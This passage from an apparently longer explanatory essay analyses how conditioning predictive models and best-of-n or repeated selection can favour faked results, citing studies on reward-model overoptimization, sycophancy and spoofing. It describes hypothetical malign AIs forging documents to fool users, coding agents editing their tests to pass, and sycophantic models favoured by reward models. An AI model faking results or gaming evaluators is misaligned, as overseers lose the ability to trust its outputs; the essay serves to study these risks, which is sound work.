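| Explanation | Probability at first | Share of results | Probability with added conditions | Share of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | 0.00001 | 0.1% | 0.00001 | 1% |
| Joke, story or prompt | 0.01 | 91% | 0.00001 | 1% |
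| Spoofer | 0.001 | 9% | 0.001 | 98% |

The added conditions make a genuine solution about ten times as common among the results, but they also raise the spoofer's share from 9% to 98%. Most of the results are now documents designed to deceive, whereas before most were jokes, which are easy to recognize.

Language models do sometimes classify an unlikely record as fake. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and it often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its answers were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

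Google's Gemini 3 did something similar in 2025 and 2026. A user's report, *Gemini's hypothetical present*, quotes reasoning in which the model suspected that real news from 2026 was satire or came from an alternate reality. Elsewhere it concluded that its search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 in November 2025 that the year was 2025, it accused him of making the evidence with generative AI, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. In effect, it inferred a spoofer when the correct explanation was that time had passed. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet access at first, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains.

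### Spoofers that fail or have no interest

The odds rule assumes that the spoofer nearly always passes the test. If it passes only with probability *s*, the odds after conditioning are *m*/(1 − *m*) × *s*/*x*. With *m* and *x* both at 0.001, a spoofer that passes one time in ten accounts for 9% of the passing results instead of 50%. If *s* is smaller than *x*, conditioning makes a spoofer less likely than before.

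This explains why an improbable prompt can be harmless. Suppose a user specifies which of the next thirty days will be rainy, and each day has an even chance of rain. Any given pattern has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, but a spoofer who doesn't know which pattern the user will name is no more likely to fake it than the weather is to produce it. The dangerous requests are the ones a spoofer can anticipate, and a request for a solution to the alignment problem is easy to anticipate.

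In a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn, a co-author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggested that users could prepare ten good conditions and pick one at random, so that a spoofer would have to guess. Lucassen replied with an example of four events that can't happen together, each with a natural probability of 1/8, any of which would help the user. If the user picks one at random, a spoofer guesses it with probability 1/4, so the odds of a spoofer double. If the user instead asks for any one of the four, the natural probability is 1/2 and the spoofer always succeeds, so the odds also double. Picking at random is therefore no better than the broader request in this case. Jermyn accepted this, though Lucassen added that picking at random might still help in more complicated cases.

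Hubinger and colleagues accept that many malign AIs wouldn't care about fooling the people who read their output, but argue that the danger remains if some would. The danger would be smaller, though. If only one such AI in a hundred would bother, *m* falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the floor falls with it. james.lucassen and evhub mention that friendly AIs might also try to plant their work in predicted worlds, but they don't work out how much this would help.

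### The predictor's probabilities

Both *m* and *x* are the predictor's probabilities, and users may not know them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a predictor that understands international politics much better than its users do. Suppose the users think a nuclear war has a 5% chance and condition on one happening. If *m* is 0.1%, they expect spoofers to have faked about 2% of the results. But if the predictor gives the war a 0.05% chance, the actual share is about 67%. Users could ask for the predictor's forecasts first, but Hubinger and colleagues think this would be much harder for questions about how the present might have been different.

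The gap can be large even for things that really happened. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, includes genuine papers published after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of them. When the prompt reminded it that its knowledge had a cutoff date, it wrongly flagged none of the ones it still judged, but it declined to judge many papers, including 52.7% of those from before the cutoff.

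The predictor's *x* can also be higher than the user expects. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model asked for surprisingly good alignment research might infer a world in which the field is further along than in ours. Suppose it gives such a world a probability of 1%, and a solution a 20% chance within it. Then *x* is at least about 0.002, however unlikely a solution seems in our world. If *m* is 0.001, the spoofer's share can't exceed about 33%.

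How much this helps depends on what else the user specifies. A prompt that describes today's field in detail, with its actual researchers and unsolved problems, is hard to reconcile with a world where the field is far ahead. This is another reason to prefer broad conditions, as james.lucassen and evhub advise.

### Whether language models reason this way

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that makes a request steadily less plausible and measures whether a language model's output shifts toward a spoofer's. The evidence comes from studies of related questions.

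The closest test of the odds rule is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same style. They treated the persona as a hidden cause whose log odds equal a starting value plus the evidence from the examples, which is the odds rule in logarithms. The fitted formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with behavior that wasn't used to fit it. The evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, though, so a hundred examples counted for less than a hundred times as much as one.

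The study also tested two other models of about the same size, but no frontier models. The hidden cause was a style of answering, which is much simpler than an unseen agent who forges documents. There is also no general proof that prompts work this way. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the best-known theoretical result, by Xie and colleagues, holds for an ideal predictor under special assumptions and doesn't cover arbitrary prompts.

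Frontier models can infer who produced a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and no tools. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the chess comparison, the date changes the likely author. Opus 5.5 used similar reasoning in 9.5% of its explanations for wholly human texts, arguing that a date placed the text before language models were common. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, the verdicts of three leading models hardly changed, so these models seem to rely mostly on the text itself. That is compatible with the odds rule if the style gives strong evidence, but it doesn't show the date effect that the chess comparison describes.

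Models also differ in how readily they reject surprising records. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) reports a language model that labeled a real video of a construction accident as fake because the injury seemed too improbable. *FutureBench* (2026) found the opposite tendency when it gave models passages containing false answers about events after their training data ended. GPT-5.1, which had rejected most of the genuine new papers in the citation test, adopted more than 91% of these false answers, even in the version that called for verification. A model's tendency to reject records when checking whether they are real evidently doesn't carry over to answering questions from them. A model that treats its prompt as genuine may continue an implausible document without accounting for who could have forged it.

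Hubinger and colleagues suggest avoiding implausible prompts by building the condition into the training data, for example by removing whatever contradicts it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried a related method, training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. The model used plausible false claims in other tasks and defended them when challenged. The training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. When a false claim was given only in a prompt, the model often acted on it but gave it up under pressure, and its internal activations differed from those for facts it had learned in ordinary training.

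## Picking the highest-scoring of many samples

With best-of-*n*, a user draws *n* samples, has the evaluator score them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The evaluator is often a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer.

Under a pass-or-fail filter, drawing more samples doesn't change the odds of selecting a fake rather than a genuine success. With best-of-*n*, each extra sample can raise the score needed to win, so the result depends increasingly on whether fakes or genuine successes get the highest scores.

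### How ranking changes a sample's probability

Let *F*(*s*) be the share of unselected samples that score below *s*, and suppose that no two samples tie. A sample with score *s* wins if the other *n* − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability *F*(*s*)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the *n* samples could be the winner, so best-of-*n* multiplies the sample's original probability by:

*n* × *F*(*s*)ⁿ⁻¹

Picking the highest-scoring of ten samples makes a median-scoring sample about 0.02 times as likely to be the output as it would be with a single draw. A sample that outscores 90% of all samples becomes 3.9 times as likely, and one at the top becomes ten times as likely.

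*F*(*s*) is at most 1, so the factor is at most *n*. Best-of-1,000 therefore makes a fake at most 1,000 times as likely, though training a model on the winners and selecting again can multiply its probability further. As *n* grows, the winners come from a smaller fraction of top scores. In *Whether or Where?*, a study of when best-of-*n* starts to do harm, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out that at *n* = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

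Researchers often describe the strength of selection by its KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average logarithm of the factor above, taken over the selected samples. For the winners, the average of log *F* is −1/*n*, so the KL divergence is:

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This formula gives 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at *n* = 10, 3.6 at *n* = 100 and 5.9 at *n* = 1,000. Many papers treated it as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with *n*.

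The formula is exact if every output has its own score and the scores vary continuously, as Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. For a model with a finite number of outputs, Beirami and colleagues found it nearly exact when *n*² times the probability of the most likely output is much less than 1. The same output then rarely appears twice among the *n* samples.

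KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare fake becomes common. Raising a fake's probability from one in a million to one in ten can take as little as 1.06 nats, less than the 1.4 nats of best-of-10. But best-of-10 can multiply a sample's probability by at most ten, so it could raise this fake's probability only to one in 100,000. This is one reason penalties on KL divergence can fail to prevent faking when a few samples get extreme scores.

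### When fakes get the top scores

If fakes outscore every honest sample, best-of-*n* returns a fake whenever the *n* samples include one. The probability of this is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table below gives the chance of picking a fake when one sample in 1,000 is fake and one in 100 is a genuine success, as in the first filtering example. In the middle column, all passing samples score the same and the user picks one of them at random, which is equivalent to a pass-or-fail filter.

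| Samples drawn | Fakes score highest | All passing samples tie | Genuine successes score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% | 0.003% |

With ten samples, the three columns hardly differ, because more than one sample rarely passes. With 1,000, the chance of picking a fake ranges from 63% to almost zero, depending only on which group scores higher. When genuine successes score highest, a fake can be picked only if there are no genuine successes among the samples. More sampling eventually makes that unlikely, and 1,000 samples nearly always include a genuine success.

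When fakes score highest, the chance that the top-scoring of *n* samples is fake is roughly *n* × *f*, where *f* is the probability that any one sample is fake, as long as that product is small. To keep this chance below 1% with 1,000 samples, *f* must be below about one in 100,000. Someone would have to examine about 300,000 unselected samples and find no fakes to be 95% confident that *f* is that low.

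A spoofer can produce whatever the evaluator would rate highest. An honest sample has about a 1/*n* chance of reaching the score needed to win, so picking the best of *n* is like imposing a condition with natural probability 1/*n*. By the odds rule, spoofers become a serious problem when *n* approaches 1/*m*, where *m* is the prior probability of a spoofer. If *m* is 0.001, a spoofer wins half the time at about 700 samples.

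### Which scores thin out faster

The scores of good and bad samples usually overlap. Raising the threshold then increases the share of fakes only if it removes a smaller proportion of the remaining fakes than of the remaining genuine successes. This can happen at some thresholds and not at others.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the scores of the right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. Right answers average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and wrong answers average 45 with a standard deviation of 15.

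| Minimum score | Right answers that reach it | Wrong answers that reach it | Wrong share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 84% | 37% | 31% |
| 60 | 50% | 16% | 24% |
| 80 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 30% |
| 90 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.012% | 80% |

Moderate selection halves the share of wrong answers, because right answers score higher on average. Strong selection raises it, because wrong answers' scores vary more and so make up most of the highest scores. An evaluator like this would look good in ordinary tests, which rarely include scores above 90.

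Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out how best-of-*n* accuracy changes with *n* for such bell curves. The averages determine whether a second sample helps, and the spreads determine where accuracy ends up as *n* grows. If right answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls toward zero. If wrong answers have the higher average but right answers have the wider spread, accuracy falls at first and eventually rises toward 100%.

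They also estimated the *n* at which the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one:

*n* ≈ exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

For the example above, the formula puts the crossover at about 90 samples. A more exact calculation gives about 1,000, because the formula relies on an approximation that suits very large *n*. The formula is more useful for showing how sensitive the crossover is to the wrong answers' standard deviation. If that were 12 instead of 15, the formula would put the crossover at more than a trillion samples.

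Gui and colleagues give a condition that doesn't depend on bell curves. The odds that an answer with a given score is right equal the odds before selection, multiplied by how common that score is among right answers relative to wrong ones. As *n* grows, the accuracy of best-of-*n* approaches that of the highest-scoring answers. Selection therefore ends up no better than picking at random if top scores are equally common among right and wrong answers, and worse if they are much more common among wrong ones.

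### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several ways that selecting on a score can go wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of these into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. A school that picks the highest-scoring of several hundred essays could run into all four.

The regressional form comes from noise. If the marks depend partly on luck, the winning essay is probably both good and lucky, so its mark overstates its quality. Suppose quality and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. Then on average, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Picking from more essays still improves the result, but by less than it raises the winning mark.

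In the extremal form, selection picks samples unlike those for which the score was reliable. For example, if longer essays are better among those of two to ten pages, a marker learns to reward length. In a large enough pile, the highest-scoring essay may then be a rambling one of 60 pages.

The causal form occurs when a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Well-informed students may write longer essays because they have more to say, but writing more doesn't make a student better informed. Picking the longest of the essays already written may therefore still find a good one, but telling students to write longer essays probably won't improve their work.

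In the adversarial form, someone manipulates the score, as when a student learns what the grader rewards and pads an essay to match.

Deliberate faking is adversarial. The spoofer, the cook who makes up temperatures and the coding agent that edits its tests all produce a good record because someone will check it. Other fakes, such as the program that rounded its numbers, are ordinary mistakes. In the vault, a thief is an adversary, but a search over action sequences could also happen to find one that blocks the lens. That would be closer to the extremal form, since the footage stops being a reliable sign of whether the diamond is there when plans are unusual.

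### When errors are independent of value

The regressional form is the easiest to analyze mathematically. A sample's score is its true value plus an error that is independent of that value. As the required score rises without limit, what happens to the average true value of the selected samples depends on how quickly very large errors become rare (Thomas and Kwa, 2023, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*).

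If two strangers have a combined height of four meters, both are probably tall, because two tall people are more likely than one giant and one person of ordinary height. If they have combined savings of $50 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Height has light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly, while wealth has heavy tails. If a predictor's errors are also heavy-tailed, an extreme score most likely comes from an ordinary sample with an enormous error.

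Thomas and Kwa proved that under two conditions, the average value of the selected samples eventually returns to the average of unselected ones, although selection may help at first. The errors must be subexponential, which roughly means that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. The values must also have clearly lighter tails than the errors, meaning that as a threshold *t* rises, the chance of an error above *t* divided by the chance of a value above *t* must grow faster than *t* itself.

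The proof divides the samples that reach *t* into four groups according to their value, using a cutoff *h* that grows much more slowly than *t*:

- Values below −*h* are rare to begin with, and these samples need an error even larger than *t*.
- Values between −*h* and *h* include almost all samples. They need an error close to *t*, but heavy tails are so flat there that an error of *t* + *h* is almost as likely as one of *t* − *h*. Selection therefore hardly favors the better samples in this group.
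- Values between *h* and *t* − *h* need a fairly large error as well. With heavy tails, two fairly large numbers are a less likely explanation than one enormous error.
- Values above *t* − *h* reach the threshold with little or no help from error, but they are much rarer than errors of that size.

Nearly all the selected samples therefore belong to the second group, and their average value is close to the original one.

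Light-tailed errors give the opposite result. If large errors become rare faster than under any exponential curve, as they do with a bell curve, the average value of the selected samples grows without limit. This requires only that values have a finite average and no upper bound.

Gui and colleagues worked out the corresponding cases for best-of-*n* when value has an upper limit, as it does when an answer is either right or wrong. With bell-curve errors, the results approach the best possible value very slowly as *n* grows. With exponential tails, they level off between the original average and the best. With heavy tails, they rise and then return to the original average, sometimes quite early. In one example where half of the answers are right and the errors are heavy-tailed (Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom), the best number of samples is 11.

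If errors are independent of value, picking the highest-scoring sample never gives a lower average value than picking at random, even when the errors have heavy tails. Faking breaks this independence. A faked report of a failed experiment has a low value but a high score, so its error is large, whereas an honest report of the same failure has a small error. Errors therefore vary more among bad samples than among good ones.

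This dependence can make selection harmful. Thomas and Kwa give an example in which the evaluator is right on average at every level of quality, yet strong selection gives worse results than picking at random. The evaluator's errors on bad samples are large and equally likely to be too high or too low, but they don't cancel because selection never picks the underrated samples. Gui and colleagues proved something similar for bell-curve errors: as *n* grows, the winner's value approaches the level with the most widely spread errors. If that is the worst level, the winners end up as bad as possible. In one set of simulations, selection eventually did harm even though the evaluator's ranking accuracy was 83%.

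The independent model may still describe errors from a tired grader or a noisy instrument. But its reassuring result about light tails doesn't apply to fakes unless someone also shows that errors are no larger for bad samples than for good ones.

### Early measurements

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI saw accuracy fall under strong selection. They introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade school math problems, and had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution by its final answer, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. On new problems, the first model wrote many solutions and the verifier picked one.

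With a moderate number of solutions to choose from, this improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. For a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search was more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They usually sampled 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit.

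Some of the solutions counted as correct in the verifier's training had faulty reasoning and reached the right answer by luck. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a verifier much smaller than the model writing the solutions still worked, and took this as a sign that verifiers may rely on fairly crude cues.

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall more systematically. Having people judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher. They then used a smaller model to select answers and measured how the gold reward changed.

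For best-of-*n*, the gold reward followed a simple curve:

gold reward = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *α* and *β* are numbers fitted to each reward model. Zero is the average gold reward without selection. The first term is the benefit of selection and the second is the harm, which grows faster. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

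For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the gold reward peaks at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. It would return to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, drawing a few times more samples than the optimum lowers the gold reward only slightly in this setup.

Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers improved them but hardly changed where the gold reward peaked.

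They attributed the gap between score and gold reward at low selection mainly to the regressional form, and the eventual decline mainly to the extremal form. They didn't expect to see the adversarial form, because their models were too weak to manipulate the evaluator, and they warned that the curve might not hold for models that could. The gold reward also came from a model, so a bad answer that both it and the smaller model scored highly would count as good.

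### Larger tests in 2026

Two studies from October 2026 tested more reward models. Gui and colleagues took existing sets of 32 answers per question, written by four language models, and had 13 reward models rank them on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-ranked eighth of the answers was less accurate than the answers as a whole, and all six involved writing code.

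When the reward model Starling-7B picked the samples, accuracy on the coding task fell by 16.5 percentage points between one sample and 32. It fell by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, a much larger model. With both models, picking from any number of samples gave lower accuracy than taking just one. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell for only one combination, peaking at two samples.

Picking the highest-scoring answer caused fewer problems in mathematics. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 1,819 math problems, and ranked them with four reward models. None of the reward models produced a statistically clear decline in accuracy when given both question and answer. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, was given only the answers to the harder problems, accuracy peaked at four samples and fell by 6 percentage points by 256. The unfamiliar format may have mattered more than the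 missing question, because the decline was no longer clear when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format.

These results suggest that overoptimization is uncommon at moderate *n*, but they can't rule out rare fakes. Gui and colleagues proved that if an evaluator is faulty only on the top-scoring share *δ* of samples, the fault can affect at most 1 − (1 − *δ*)ⁿ of selections, the same formula as for fakes that outscore everything. A fault in the top one sample in 10,000 would affect at most 0.3% of selections at *n* = 32, but up to 63% at *n* = 10,000. They also proved that no test up to a given *n* can show that accuracy won't fall at larger *n*.

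Yano and colleagues studied much larger samples, with 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests, and six reward models scored the answers. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* often improved slowly, leveled off or got worse, even where the chance of at least one right answer kept rising. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination eventually makes selection fail.

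The two studies are compatible, since a problem that is rare at 32 samples can become common at thousands. But most of the language models in both were small or several years old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger, because it appeared with different evaluators, tasks and research groups.

### Convincing but false answers

The math experiments used answers that models had written to be correct, but Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied answers meant to persuade in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They collected 266 common misconceptions and instructed a version of Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model, to agree with a user who believed them. For each misconception, they drew 4,096 replies and selected one with the reward model that Anthropic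 had used to train Claude 2.

For comparison, they also selected replies with an ideal evaluator that always picked a truthful reply if there was one. On the hardest misconceptions, the ideal evaluator still returned a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because none of the samples were truthful. The Claude 2 reward model returned a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. So on roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was among the samples.

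Selection still made the replies more truthful overall, which is unsurprising because the model had been told to agree with the user. In a separate test with up to 32 ordinary samples, selecting with the same reward model also reduced two kinds of sycophancy. The reward model tended to score truthful replies higher, but not by enough to reliably outweigh persuasive writing.

Sharma and colleagues also compared individual replies and found that the reward model scored a persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still won 45% of the time. The falsehoods had an advantage because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 samples using another reward model. People without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions became harder,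 so collecting more judgments like theirs might not solve the problem.

Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is more limited than these results might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, across three collections of human preferences, people preferred somewhat more validating answers on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. An evaluator trained on such data may still favor flattery on some topics, but it won't favor flattery everywhere.

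### Honest mistakes and deliberate fakes

When a wrong math answer gets a high score, the evaluator has usually made an accidental error. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more data made such errors less harmful. But whoever fakes a result deliberately can aim for whatever the evaluator rewards. Fakes can then cluster at the top scores instead of becoming rarer as scores rise, so evidence from accidental errors may lead us to underestimate the risk.

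Zhong and colleagues found that coding agents already do this with tests. But the cheating studies mostly counted passes instead of ranking samples by score, while the best-of-*n* studies used models that weren't told to manipulate the evaluator and didn't appear to try. The sycophancy experiment falls in between, since its model was told to be persuasive but wasn't told to target a particular reward model.

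Whether a deliberate fake can be picked also depends on the scoring. If a test suite gives one point for each test passed, a program that only returns the expected answers ties with a correct program at full marks, so ranking is no worse than filtering. If the user wants the fastest program that passes, the fake has an advantage, because returning a stored answer takes less time than computing it. A score with no maximum, such as speed, can rank fakes above every genuine success, and drawing more samples then makes it almost certain that a fake will be picked.

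## Selecting in repeated rounds

A developer who wants much better samples usually selects a little, builds on the winners and selects again, because this takes less compute than drawing a million samples and keeping one. Some developers train the model on the winners, and others put them in the next prompt as examples. These rounds add up to strong selection only if the standard is higher in each round than in the rounds before it.

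### The same filter twice

Suppose a developer keeps the programs that pass a set of tests and trains a model to reproduce exactly that mixture. Every program the new model writes passes the tests, and the share of fakes is still *f*/(*f* + *g*), as it was among the accepted programs. Running the same tests again rejects nothing, so further rounds don't change that share.

This holds only if the tests give the same result every time. If faulty programs crash on half of their runs, three more runs will catch seven out of eight of them, but a program that cheats deliberately will probably pass all three. If the developer changes the tests or the tasks, the second round is a new filter with its own *f* and *g*.

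### Rounds of best-of-*n*

The score needed to win rises each round, because the winners of one round compete with each other in the next. The best of *n* samples scores below *s* only if all *n* do. So if *F*(*s*) is the share of unselected samples that score below *s*, the share of winners below *s* is *F*(*s*)ⁿ. A model that copies the winners exactly starts the second round from this distribution, and the second round raises it to the power *n*. After *M* rounds, the result is the same as picking the best of *n*ᴹ samples from the original model.

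So three rounds of best-of-10 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,000, even though the developer never draws more than ten samples to pick each winner. The table shows the effect when one original sample in 1,000 is fake and fakes outscore everything else.

| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent single selection | Chance that the winner is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 10 | 1.0% |
| 2 | Best of 100 | 9.5% |
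| 3 | Best of 1,000 | 63% |
| 4 | Best of 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

Checking the model early may not reveal the problem. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, half of the answers were wrong, and the wrong answers had scores that were lower on average but more variable. One round of best-of-10 reduces the share of winners that are wrong from half to about a quarter. By the third round, the share is back to close to half, and after the fourth, most winners are wrong.

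Comparing each model only with the one before it can also understate how far the models have moved from the original. After three rounds of best-of-10, the third model has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the original, while adding up the 1.4 nats from each round gives only 4.2.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) used this compounding deliberately. Their method trains a model so that a single draw resembles the best of several, which avoids drawing many samples for every user. In one experiment, a model that summarizes news articles learned to imitate the best of 4, 8 or 16 samples from the original model. Its scores leveled off, sooner when it imitated the best of fewer samples. In other runs, the model imitated only the best of two or four samples, but the researchers updated the model that supplied those samples every 1,000 training steps, and scores kept rising.

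The repeated method achieved about the same score for a given distance from the original model, so it moved further along the usual trade-off without avoiding it. Sessa and colleagues warn that using too many samples eventually causes overoptimization, and they present the repeated method as a way to avoid choosing the number in advance. But adding rounds has the same effect, so someone still has to decide when to stop. They can't rely on the rising scores to decide, because those came from the reward model that the training was optimizing.

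They also conjecture that best-of-*n* may resist faking better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because only a sample's rank matters. A fake with an enormous score gains no more than one that barely wins. This means one round can multiply a fake's probability by at most *n*, but over *M* rounds the limit rises to *n*ᴹ.

Real training never copies the winners exactly. Training can't directly reinforce a fake that is too rare to turn up in any round. But training rounds are large. With ten samples for each of 50,000 prompts, a fake with a probability of one in 100,000 will turn up about five times. If it scores highest each time, it will be selected for all of those prompts and become about ten times as common in the next round's training data.

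### Softer choices

People who choose among samples don't always pick the one with the highest score. The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures per request, and a public dataset collects the ones they chose to enlarge. Later models may train on such collections. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when this selection and training are repeated.

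In their model, a user sees *K* samples and picks one with probability proportional to *e*ʳ, where *r* measures how much the user likes it. When *K* is very large, training on the picks multiplies each sample's probability by *e*ʳ and rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1. After *T* rounds, the factor is *e*ᵀʳ.

Suppose users like fakes slightly more, so that *r* is 1 point higher for a fake than for a genuine success. Each round then makes fakes about 2.7 times as common relative to genuine successes, and ten rounds make them about 22,000 times as common. If there was one fake for every 1,000 genuine successes at the start, there are about 22 fakes for every genuine success after ten rounds. With few samples to choose from, the change is slower, because a single round can't multiply any sample's probability by more than *K*.

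A common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback maximizes the reward minus a penalty of *β* times the KL divergence from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues showed that *T* rounds of picking and retraining, with very large *K*, have the same effect as this training with *β* = 1/*T*. Each added round is therefore like weakening the penalty, even though nobody decided to do so.

They also proved that if the original model can produce samples with the highest possible reward, repeated retraining converges on those samples and keeps their original proportions. If fakes and genuine successes earn the same top reward, fakes end up with the same share as under a pass-or-fail filter. If only fakes earn the top reward, their share approaches 100%, however rare they were at first.

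The experiments used small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 pictures, a simulated user kept 2,500 and the model retrained on those. When the simulated user preferred airplanes, the model ended up drawing almost nothing else. In another test, the user preferred the pictures that an image classifier was most confident about. The classes became steadily more unequal even though the user wasn't selecting by class, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

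Mixing real pictures into every round kept the classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose for a time and then leveled off. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a mixture can limit the drift permanently. Let *s* be the share of picked samples in each round's training data, with the rest coming from the original distribution. If *s* is less than 1/*K*, their update rule implies that no sample's probability can ever exceed its original value multiplied by:

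(1 − *s*)/(1 − *sK*)

With four samples to choose from and picks making up 20% of the data, the limit is a factor of four. A fake that started at one in 1,000 stays below four in 1,000 no matter how many rounds follow. The limit keeps fakes from becoming common, but it doesn't remove those already in the original data.

A small share of real data may not protect a model if an attacker manipulates which samples are picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that it did not in tests on the same ten classes of pictures.

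### Chains of conditions

Adding conditions to a predictor's prompt compounds in a similar way. By the odds rule, one condition with natural probability *x* multiplies the odds of a spoofer by 1/*x*. The chance of meeting *k* independent conditions naturally is *x*ᵏ, but a spoofer can meet all of them, so they multiply the odds by 1/*x*ᵏ. If *m* is 0.001 and each condition has a natural probability of 0.1, a spoofer accounts for 1% of the results after one condition, 9% after two, 50% after three and 91% after four.

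Adding a condition changes the odds less when it usually goes together with one already required. For example, if important textbooks nearly always get reviews, asking for a review as well as the textbook barely changes the odds. Repeating a condition word for word doesn't change them at all.

Hubinger and colleagues consider a user who needs more research than one prediction can safely provide. Predicting only a short period leaves less time for someone in the predicted world to build a malign AI. The user might therefore ask for one year of research, paste the result into a new prompt as work that already exists today, and ask for another year. They warn against this because a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Each repetition makes the starting point less likely, while the probability that a spoofer faked everything from the beginning stays about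 the same.

A language model always reads its own output as it writes, so reuse alone can't be the whole problem. Continuing an unselected sample is the same as drawing one longer sample. The pasted research is different because the new prompt gives it an earlier date, when it would have been far less likely to exist.

Hubinger and colleagues add that a predictor may recognize its own writing. If it concludes that it is predicting itself, anything it writes next counts as a correct prediction, so its output is hard to foresee. This conclusion also limits how far the improbability can compound, because the predictor eventually infers, correctly, that a model like itself wrote the research. But it may not expect such a model to be safe.

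### Parallel runs

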